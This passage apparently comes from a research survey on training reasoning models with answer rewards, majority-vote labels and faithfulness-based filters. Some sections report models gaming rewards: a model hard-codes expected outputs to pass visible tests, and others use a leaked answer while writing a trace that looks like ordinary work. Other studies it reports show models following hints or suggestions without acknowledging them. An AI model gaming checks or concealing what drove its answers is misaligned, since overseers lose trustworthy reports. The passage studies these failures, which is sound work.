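Larger and more accurate models also guess. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took traces from two 30-billion-parameter models, cut each one off after 90% of the reasoning, and generated new endings. If the first 90% had established the answer, nearly every new ending should have reached it. For short traces with right answers to hard problems, only 74% did. This shortfall was smaller for longer traces. New endings also led to the right answer for a substantial fraction of traces that had originally ended in a wrong one.

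This suggests that a correct-answer filter rewards many guesses, though 74% is not the share of sound traces. A sound trace can leave its hardest step until last, and some new endings would then get that step wrong. Conversely, an opening that relies on a dependable shortcut would lead to the right answer every time.

The finding is relevant to the common practice of making reasoning models cheaper to run by giving extra reward for short traces with right answers. Qian and colleagues point out that these traces are the most likely to be guesses. In the two-method calculation, this bonus works like a higher pass rate for guessing.

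Qian and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reward for each trace with the average reward of eight new endings. With this change, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 95.4% on AIME 2026 and 93.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 91.5% and 89.2% under ordinary GRPO. GRPO with eight times as many traces per problem reached only 91.9% and 89.0%, so extra sampling alone does not explain the gain. For a Qwen model of the same size, the improvements were about one and two points. The best checkpoint of each run was chosen by its scores on these same contests, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods somewhat.

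The averages make the reward more precise but barely change the long-run reward for a guess. An opening that leads to the right answer 74% of the time gets an average reward of 0.74 under either scheme, though GRPO needs more samples to estimate it. This fits Rad and colleagues' claim that random noise mostly slows training, and the new method needed fewer steps to reach its best accuracy in three of Qian and colleagues' four comparisons. Like per-step credit, the new method would not remove a shortcut that works on the training problems.

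### Sound traces multiply, and so do flawed ones

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that answer rewards improve reasoning. Training improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the original model often catches up when given enough attempts per problem, as Zhu and colleagues also found. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find answers it could already reach. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the correct answers the original model reaches only after repeated attempts are lucky, and that an answer should count only if the reasoning is also correct.

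They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version other researchers had trained with answer rewards, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge the traces. When they required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Deng's audit supports their explanation. It included 65 correct answers from other models to problems that the newly trained model never solved, and all 65 relied on faulty reasoning.

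Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO. Let α be the probability that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the probability that an unsound one does, and *c* the current share of sound traces. The average weight that GRPO gives to a trace is

(1 − *c*)(α − β)/σ for sound traces and −*c*(α − β)/σ for unsound ones.

So if α is greater than β, training makes sound traces more likely and unsound ones less likely. Wen and colleagues assume this inequality, arguing that pretraining gives models a strong sense of logic, and they expect the gap to widen during training.

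A complete trace that reaches the right answer is more likely to be sound, because valid steps that cover the whole problem nearly always end in the right answer and invalid steps often do not. It does not necessarily follow that a model trained on such traces will write more sound ones, since it can learn to use a method more often without learning to avoid mistakes in it.

Suppose a model tries the sound method 95% of the time but makes a slip in one out of five of those attempts, always reaching a wrong answer. The other 5% of the time, it uses a shortcut that always works on the training problems. Then 76% of its traces are sound and all of those pass, while only 21% of its unsound traces pass, so the condition of the theorem holds. The filter discards the slips, and 94% of the kept traces are sound. If training on them also stopped the model from slipping, 94% of its new traces would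 be sound too. If the model kept slipping in one out of five attempts at the sound method, only 75% of its new traces would be sound, slightly below the original 76%. After ten such rounds, the shortcut would account for 33% of its traces and sound reasoning for 54%, while accuracy on the training problems would have risen from 81% to 87%.

Real training falls between the two cases because it usually makes a model more reliable and also shifts its choice of method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models fall short of the ideal, and that developers often need to fine-tune a model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning.

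In one run, *FAPO* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer rewards on a large set of mathematics problems and used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in the traces that reached the right answer. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right-answer traces with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. This is evidence against both the expectation that training cleans up reasoning by itself and the expectation that it makes flawed reasoning increasingly common.

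A separate analysis in the paper, which involved no training, gave some reason to expect flawed traces to decline. It sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Among correct answers, flawed traces were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. If training followed the same pattern, most of the flawed reasoning would disappear. That did not happen in the real run, which suggests that rewarding flawed traces kept the model writing them.

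These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' because the two papers use different denominators. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, sound traces increase from 28% to 49% of all attempts, and right answers with flawed reasoning increase from 12% to 21%. Wen and colleagues would correctly find more sound reasoning, but a reader who looks only at traces with right answers would find them no more trustworthy than before. Both kinds of trace replace traces with wrong answers, the only ones a correct-answer filter can detect. Zhang's self-training experiment showed much the same pattern under the correct-answer filter.

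The 30% figure depends on the model used as judge. On a benchmark of solutions with correct answers, Qwen3-32B flagged 90.8% of the flawed ones, and 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. It therefore overcounted flawed solutions by about 7%, which would hardly change the 30% figure. Smaller judges can be much less reliable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged nearly all the flawed solutions, but about three in ten of its flags were wrong. These errors were often over something trivial, such as an unsimplified fraction.

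### When the answer does not depend on the steps

A correct-answer filter can select for good steps only if the steps affect the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the influence and sufficiency of its reasoning traces before and after training. To measure influence, they cut the trace off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the trace and tested whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, would give the same answer with and without seeing the question.

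Training improved accuracy, but it reduced the trace's influence on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, influence ended near zero, so the model would have given nearly the same answer without the trace. On one task that involves a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans that never carried out the operations. On tasks where influence and sufficiency both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much.

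In these cases, sound and unsound traces pass the filter at the same rate because they lead to the same answer. The filter then puts no pressure on the steps, which can drift in any direction. Both measures did rise reliably on the tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model could solve many of the other tasks without reasoning, which would also explain why traces that started out influential tended to stay so. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the results do not directly contradict Wen and colleagues. But they do show that rising accuracy is poor evidence of better reasoning on tasks that a small model can learn to do without a reasoning trace.

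### Penalizing flawed traces that pass

*FAPO* then lowers the reward for the flawed traces to test whether they do any harm. In its baseline, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. In the modified version, a right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0. GRPO compares each trace with the average of its group, so training makes the flawed traces more likely until sound traces outnumber wrong answers, and then less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two sound traces, two flawed ones with right answers, and four with wrong answers. The average reward is −0.25, so a flawed trace scores above average and becomes more likely. As the model improves, a group might contain five sound traces, two flawed ones and one wrong answer. The average is then 0.5, and the flawed traces become less likely.

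The reason for this design is that flawed traces seem to be useful early in training. In a preliminary run that treated them as wrong from the start, the model improved more slowly at first and then overtook the baseline. *FAPO* describes flawed traces as stepping stones that help a model reach right answers before it can reach them by sound reasoning.

Checking every trace with Qwen3-32B would have been too slow, so the paper trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the errors, partly by rewarding it for locating them accurately. The smaller model did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, which had labeled its training data, and added less than 20% to the training time.

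For Qwen2.5-32B, the penalty raised the average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and science from 51.0% to 54.8%, with gains on all six. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's score rose from 32.1 to 36.8, and to 39.6 with a harsher penalty that counted against flawed traces sooner. Both versions used the same problems and correct-answer check, and the traces did not get longer, so the gains are evidence against the view that unsound steps do little harm. However, the penalty also brings in information from another model, and some of the gain may come from this extra supervision rather than from removing a harmful influence.

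The reasoning also improved, at least in mathematics. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B both measured these shares and supplied the labels for the error-finding model, so the trained model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of error that Qwen3-32B detects. In a manual check, flawed traces also fell, from four to two on AIME 2024 and from one to none on AIME 2025, but the check covered only 20 traces per model on each contest.

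*FAPO* tested an alternative reward, the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident in and skip the rest. Its early progress stalled, and it jumped to conclusions more often than before.

The penalty helped much less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The flawed share was 45.7% without the penalty and 42.0% with it, and the manual check found flaws in 10 of 20 traces without it and 7 of 20 with it. All the training problems were in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom leads to the right number. Bad arguments often lead to the right answer on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few options.

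## What happens when the majority answer serves as the label

A correct-answer filter can remove a shortcut only because someone outside the model knows the answers. When nobody does, developers can use the model's majority answer as the label instead. Zuo and colleagues did this with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test problems without using their answers.

The label for each problem is the majority answer among its 64 traces, and half of those traces then go into a GRPO update. When the problem next comes up, the updated model generates new traces and their majority answer becomes the new label, so the labels change as the model does.

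### Ten answers to one problem

The right answer for the two $60 shirts at 20 percent off is $96, and the shortcut gives $100. Suppose a model samples ten answers, and GRPO turns the rewards into weights as before.

| Sampled answers | Label | Rewards that match the truth | Weight on $96 | Weight on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six $96, two $100, two others | $96 | 10 of 10 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Three $96, five $100, two others | $100 | 2 of 10 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
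| One $96, two $100, seven others, all different | $100 | 7 of 10 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

When the majority answer is correct, the vote works as well as an answer key. When five traces vote for the wrong answer, $100, training makes the shortcut more likely and the sound method less likely. The label in the last row is also wrong, but seven of the ten traces still get the reward an answer key would have given them, because a wrong answer that doesn't match the wrong label earns zero either way. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

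They use it to explain their results on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, the majority vote was right on 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that its most common answer made up 16.6% of its samples. On GPQA-Diamond, where the multiple-choice format allows few different wrong answers, six models' scores changed by amounts ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

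The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model is right 13% of the time, a checker that gave every trace zero would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. When a problem's label is wrong, no right answer earns a reward and some wrong ones do, so the quantity *J* that Rad and colleagues defined is negative. Lucky hits from scattered answers bring *J* closer to zero but cannot make it positive, so the reward still favors wrong answers.

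In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the rewards that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received while training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. About 94% of the rewards were correct both early and late in training. In the last part of training, however, 82% of the incorrect rewards were given to wrong answers, which directly reinforces mistakes.

### How wrong labels cancel

The lucky hit therefore limits the damage from a wrong label but cannot explain why models improve on problems where the vote is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this improvement to the other problems in the batch. Every problem updates the same weights, and in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own traces account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label thus matters mainly when it pushes the model in the same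 direction as other wrong labels.

They split the majority-label update into a part along the true-answer update and a part at right angles to it. Let *R* be the length of the sideways part relative to the true-answer update, *B* the number of problems in the batch, and ε the share with wrong labels. If the error from a wrong label is about as large as an ordinary problem's contribution, their formula becomes

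*R*² = ε × [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ_g].

Here ρ_g measures how closely the true-answer contributions of different problems align, and ρ_e does the same for the sideways errors. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors don't align at all (ρ_e = 0), *R* is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If they align as closely as the true-answer contributions do (ρ_e = 0.02), *R* is 0.35 with 256 problems and never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

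In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority labels aligned about as little as errors from random rewards would. The first training batch contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update as a whole would make right answers more likely on 82% of them. In an experiment with a smaller model, they also deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule that penalized the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones destroyed it.

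In a more extreme test, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model grew more certain of those wrong answers, yet it improved on two other sets of contest problems. Some of that improvement may have little to do with reasoning. He and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that early gains come partly from learning the expected answer format.

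Wilson and colleagues measured each update separately, but small differences add up over a run. Training on true answers still gave better final results on new problems than training on majority answers. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when many problems share an error, as with a widely held misconception, or when the model revisits the same problems until their errors accumulate.

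### The slide toward one answer

Longer runs show another danger. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority labels from 32 samples per problem and compared it with a copy trained on true answers. They used three sets of mathematics problems for training and tested both models on contest problems from outside those sets. At first the two models improved at about the same rate. Majority labels matched the best result from true answers on two of the sets, and on all three, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

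On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the accuracy of the model trained on majority answers peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen fewer than 10,000 problems by the peak, so repeated problems cannot have caused the collapse. As accuracy fell, the reward the model assigned itself and its distance from the original model both jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same template answer to almost every problem.

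That template earns the maximum possible reward. A trace earns 1 when it matches the most common answer, so the average reward for a problem is the share of samples that agree. A model that solves a problem in 70% of its attempts averages 0.7, while one that answers "0" to everything averages 1 on every problem. Perfect reasoning would also average 1, but it is much harder to learn. Once all the samples agree, they receive identical rewards, so their weights are zero and the reward can't correct the model.

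Very small problem sets seem to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer for each problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model's answers to each problem came to agree, leaving nothing more to learn from, before training could push it to ignore the question. A large set keeps adding new problems, and giving the same answer to every problem guarantees agreement even on those the model has never seen.

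He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. Training on the full set still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with settings tuned for stability. But training can also fail on small sets. When Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, three runs collapsed. One 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions.

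The simplest protection is early stopping, in which developers halt training when accuracy on held-out problems peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers. Accuracy on the test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping by this small set kept the model close to its best on all of them. But early stopping could not extend the gains, and the best model reached only about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers.

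Two other methods delayed or avoided the collapse. The first took every label from the original model before training began. Because these labels differ between problems, giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns the full reward, and training stayed stable with about the same accuracy. The second trained only on the one-third of problems where the model's votes agreed most. That run went through its problems three times without collapsing and performed nearly as well as training on true answers for the whole set. Fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, and selecting by agreement keeps any mistake that most samples share.

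Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through TTRL in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across their experiments, 21.6% of the problems were ones the model could initially solve but got worse at, and only 0.7% were ones it learned from scratch. On many of the problems where the model got worse, right answers won some early votes, then disappeared and rarely came back.

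The damage varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with that model's average accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had almost stopped giving right answers to more than half of the problems, its accuracy would be below 50%, so some of the declines were probably partial or came at a different point in training.

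### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strongly training must favor variety to keep several answers in play. They call anything in the reward or loss that does so exploration. Their basic model covers one problem with *n* possible answers. An answer with probability *p*_i earns a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is also *p*_i. An additional term of strength *c* pulls all the probabilities toward 1/*n*. The logit of each answer then changes at the rate

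*p*_i(*p*_i − *S*) + *c*(1/*n* − *p*_i),

where *S* is the sum of all the squared probabilities.

When the probabilities are nearly equal, an answer that leads by a small amount δ gains about δ/*n* from the reward and loses *c*δ to exploration. Its lead therefore grows if *c* is below 1/*n*. Later, when one answer has probability *M* and the others share the rest equally, the two effects balance at

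*c* = [*n*/(*n* − 1)] × *M*(1 − *M*).

The right-hand side is largest at *M* = 1/2, where it equals *n*/(4(*n* − 1)). If the pull is stronger than this, no leader can persist. For ten possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278, and they separate three regimes.

| Strength of exploration | Outcome with ten possible answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer takes over |
| Between 0.1 and 0.278 | The starting probabilities decide |
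| Above 0.278 | All answers become equally likely |

At a strength of 0.15, for example, if the other answers are equally common, a leading answer settles at 84% if it starts above 16% and fades away if it starts below that. Prevention is therefore easiest early in training, before any answer has a large lead.

With groups of 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.0875 and 0.2431. Replacing the agreement reward with TTRL's majority reward raises them to 0.363 and 0.766, so a setting that prevents collapse under one reward may fail under the other. The majority-reward figures are for the case where one answer leads and the alternatives are equally common.

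Hwang and Hwang prove that below the lower boundary, training almost always ends with whichever answer was most common at the start, whether or not it is right. He et al. prove a similar result for majority labels without exploration, where the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 as long as the vote never changes.

Stronger exploration does not change which answer leads. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any smooth update that treats all answers alike, including the pull toward equal probabilities and a bonus for rare answers. If two answers ever had the same probability, such an update would change both equally, so they would stay level forever. Two answers that start apart can therefore never meet, and neither can overtake the other. If the shortcut's answer starts at 50% and the right answer at 30%, exploration can narrow the gap and keep the right answer from disappearing,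 but it cannot put the right answer ahead.

They then tried a bonus for rare answers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 128 problems from MATH-500 chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. An answer given by a share *s* of the group received an extra −*c* log *s*. If one trace in a group of eight gives a different answer from the other seven, it receives *c* log 8, and each of the others receives 1 + *c* log(8/7). The minority trace therefore receives more when *c* log 7 is greater than 1, which means *c* is above 0.514.

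With the bonus at *c* = 0.6, at most 2% of the eligible problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, compared with 66% to 79% without it. When the same bonus was added after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation, 62% to 77% of the problems still collapsed.

| Model | Right on a single attempt (pass@1) | Right at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) | Right when a separate model picks from 32 attempts |
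|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | — | 60.3% |
| Majority labels | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority labels with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept right answers among the model's samples on many more problems, but it lost nearly all of the improvement on single attempts. Some loss is to be expected, because the bonus rewards answers that differ from the majority whether they are right or wrong. When a separate model picked the answer, the untrained model beat both trained ones. Training on majority labels had improved the model's single attempts but made its samples less useful to anyone who could recognize a right answer among them. The experiment used one model family and an unusually difficult mix of problems, on which TTRL did not improve the majority vote, so the size of these effects may differ in other settings.

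Preserving minority answers is worthwhile only if they include right ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often they do for three models, with 16 responses per question. When the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the responses could have helped.

### A shortcut that most samples share

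When most samples use the same shortcut, the conditions that make majority labels work no longer hold. The samples keep reaching the same wrong answer, so there are few lucky hits, where a wrong answer is still penalized because it differs from the wrong label. The shortcut also produces related errors on many problems, and these are less likely to cancel out.

When a model is more likely to be wrong than right on a problem with two possible answers, taking more samples makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote among 11 independent samples is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version for voters that share causes of error. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that those shared causes leave each voter less than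 50% likely to be right. Samples from one model share the same training and weights, so a misconception can easily affect most of them.

Adding problems on which a shortcut fails is the remedy when the answers are known, but it can reinforce the shortcut when the majority answer serves as the label. Suppose 60% of a model's traces use the shirt shortcut and 40% use the sound method, which gives the right answer 70% of the time and scattered wrong answers otherwise. When the prices add up to $100, both methods support the right label. When they don't, the shortcut's wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and the right answer only 28%, so the filter keeps every trace that uses the shortcut and discards every trace that uses the sound method correctly.

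If the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the problems, it still always passes under majority labels, while the sound method passes 35% of the time. By the two-method calculation, one round of filtered fine-tuning then raises the shortcut's share from 60% to 81%. If the shortcut gave the right answer on every problem, its share would rise only to 68%. With known answers and the original mix of problems, its share would fall to 52%.

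The outcome depends sharply on how common the shortcut is at the start. In this example, the majority answer on the revealing problems is wrong when the shortcut produces more than 41% of the samples. The threshold is below half because slips in the sound method split its votes among different answers. Below 41%, the majority answer is right and works like a known answer, so the revealing problems help remove the shortcut.

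The vote alone doesn't show which side of this threshold a model is on. As Wang and colleagues point out, a decisive majority can look highly reliable even when it is wrong. Weighting votes by how strongly the samples agree would therefore give a widely shared shortcut more influence. Correcting the shortcut requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a tool check, a second model with different errors, or a few known answers.

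Wrong majority answers to ordinary mathematics problems seem to be mostly specific to each problem, which is why the results of Wilson and colleagues are encouraging. Their deliberately coordinated errors are closer to a shared shortcut, but they measured how those errors affected the direction of an update, not a full training run. Africa and Mani's planted shortcut barely changed under self-training, but it concerned restaurant reviews. It is therefore still unknown whether majority labels would entrench a shared shortcut in mathematical reasoning as quickly as the calculation suggests.

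## Whether filtering by attribution removes shortcuts

Filtering by known answers or majority labels doesn't check the steps of a trace. An attribution filter does, by keeping a trace or part of one only if the final answer depends on it. This should help against shortcuts, because a model that takes a shortcut often doesn't need the reasoning it writes. In an example from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a problem's ID number reveals the answer, and the model uses the number while writing a trace that looks like ordinary work. The paper's test cuts the trace off at several points, forces the model to answer, and records how early the answer earns the reward. A model that already has the answer needs only a small part of its trace to earn it. This test detected such cheating better than a monitor that read the trace.

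But a model can also write down its shortcut and rely on it, as in the shirt trace. The answer then depends on the steps, as it does in sound reasoning.

### How to measure dependence

Most tests change the trace and record what happens to the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four changes: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, replacing the whole trace with meaningless symbols, and rewording its opening. If the model relies on the content of its trace, rewording should not affect the answer, and the other three changes should make the original answer less likely.

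Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, tested one step at a time. They replaced the step with an irrelevant fact in the same style, had the model rewrite everything after it, and calculated

score = log P(original answer | original trace) − log P(original answer | altered trace).

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

Deleting a step can underestimate its importance, because later steps may already contain its result. Wang and colleagues, who split traces at words such as "Wait", therefore used integrated gradients, which deletes nothing. A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers. The method moves these numbers gradually from neutral values *x*′ to their real values *x*, and measures along the way how sensitive the prediction *F* of the correct answer is to each one:

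attribution of number *i* = (*x*_i − *x*_i′) × average of ∂*F*/∂*x*_i along the path.

The sum over a token's numbers is positive if the token makes the correct answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Each segment of *N* tokens then gets two scores:

strength = Σ|attribution| / √*N*

consistency = |Σ attribution| / Σ|attribution|

A segment of four tokens with attributions of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 has a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. Wang and colleagues selected the strongest segments that together made up 70% of a trace's total strength. They then dropped any with a consistency above 0.8, since text that pushes in only one direction tends to restate the answer or badly mislead the model. Strength ignores the sign of the attributions, so a segment that pushes toward a wrong answer can still count as important. Wang and colleagues chose this because exploring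 a wrong approach can help a model find the right one.

Different tests can give different results. Sun and colleagues scored three models' traces with one test, trained each model on its own highest-scoring traces or on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring traces, and then applied the other tests. Training on one of the four tests that alter the trace improved the score on another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Chance alone would give about 36. Training on a different test, which makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes, improved scores on the others more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

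A test can even rank models in the wrong order. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models on questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet the DeepSeek model seemed to rely on its reasoning more, as measured by how much the answer shifts when the model has no access to its trace.

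Asking a model what it relied on cannot replace testing what changes its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) removed users' suggestions from prompts to find out which ones had changed a model's answer. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged the influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two acknowledged them more often, but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference.

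### Four kinds of trace

A trace that correctly prices two $50 shirts at 20 percent off can be one of four kinds, because its steps may be sound or unsound and, in either case, the answer may or may not depend on them.

| | The answer depends on the steps | The answer does not depend on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | The model calculates 40 + 40 and answers $80 | The model writes 40 + 40 but would have answered $80 anyway |
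| Unsound steps | The model writes 50 − 20 = 30 and 30 + 50 = 80, and takes its answer from there | The model writes the same wrong steps but remembers $80 from a similar problem |

A perfectly accurate attribution filter keeps the traces in the first column and discards those in the second. It removes shortcuts that the model uses without writing them down, such as the leaked answer in the ID number. It also discards sound reasoning on problems the model could solve without that reasoning, and it keeps any shortcut that the model both states and uses.

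Such a filter may favor the stated shortcut. A careful trace often checks its result, for instance by also taking 20 percent off the $100 total. Either calculation then supports the answer, so removing one changes little and both get low scores. A shortcut trace has no second calculation to support its answer, so its step scores higher. If both methods always reach the right answer, but the filter keeps 80% of the shortcut traces and only 50% of the sound ones, then by the two-method calculation the shortcut's share would grow from 30% to 41% in one round.

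Deleting unused steps does not solve the problem. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a procedure that prunes each trace to the steps needed to reach the correct answer, then fine-tunes on the shortened traces. This pruning would keep both shirt mistakes, because removing either one alone makes the total wrong.

Dropping unused traces may also leave an unwritten shortcut in place. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies models trained to calculate (*a* − *b*) × *c* in arithmetic modulo 38, writing down *a* − *b* first. The answer is easier to guess when *c* is 0, 2 or 19 (if *c* is 0, for example, the answer is always 0), and the models skipped the written step more often on these problems. A filter like the one in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which keeps only examples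 where errors in the trace badly hurt performance, would tend to discard such problems. The model would then no longer practice the shortcut, but it would also see no examples that teach it to solve those problems properly.

Jia and colleagues came closest to testing what happens to a planted shortcut when training makes answers depend more on the trace. They changed how reinforcement learning updates the model rather than filtering traces. In their most successful version, only the model's processing of the trace contributes directly to the update, so training is less able to strengthen a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the trace.

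In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but rarely mentioned them. With the modified training, the model mentioned the guess much more often in its traces and was substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In a second experiment, no version of training removed the shortcut. The model had to repair computer programs and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see, so it could succeed by writing a table of the expected outputs. Every version of training increased this cheating, and the models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces almost never revealed the trick with ordinary training, but often did with the modified training. Similarly, a model trained on mathematics problems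 without hints and then given wrong hints followed them about as often under either method. With the modified training, though, the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces that followed it.

In these last two cases, greater dependence on the trace made the shortcut visible without removing it. That helps someone reading the traces, but an attribution filter would be more likely to keep a trace that shows the shortcut than one that leaves it out.

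### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues, who found that answer rewards often weaken the link between trace and answer, measured that link in two ways. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) uses truncation. If *p*_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer after seeing the first *k* of the trace's *T* tokens,

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*_k, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For two probabilities *p* and *q* it is

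JS(*p*, *q*) = h((*p* + *q*)/2) − [h(*p*) + h(*q*)]/2, where h(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*).

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer after each is 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. JS(0.2, 0.9) is about 0.28, so CIR is (0.28 + 0.28 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.14. If the model had been almost sure from the start, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.9 and 0.9, CIR would be below 0.001. The trace with two wrong steps about the shirts would have the same CIR as a sound trace with the same probabilities.

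CIR also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the probability stayed at 0.2 until the last of the four tokens, CIR would rise to 0.21. If the model added four tokens of checking after reaching its answer, CIR would fall to 0.07. A model rewarded for CIR could therefore raise its score by delaying the decisive step or by not checking its work.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) compares the answers that GPT-4o-mini gives from the trace with and without the question:

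SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they do not.

A trace that applies the shirt shortcut to two $50 shirts would score 1, because its steps lead to $80 with or without the question. With $60 shirts, the steps alone lead to $100, but a verifier given the question might correct the mistake and answer $96, so the trace would score 0. SR can catch the shortcut when it gives a wrong answer, but a correct-answer filter would already have rejected those traces.

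During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzle tasks and SR fell on 17, but tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores (the rank correlations were 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to preserve useful reasoning more than it creates it. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about five percentage points more accurate on average than one trained to reason. Where at least one score ended high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with changes in CIR.

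Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on step-by-step explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers removed.

| Explanations used | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
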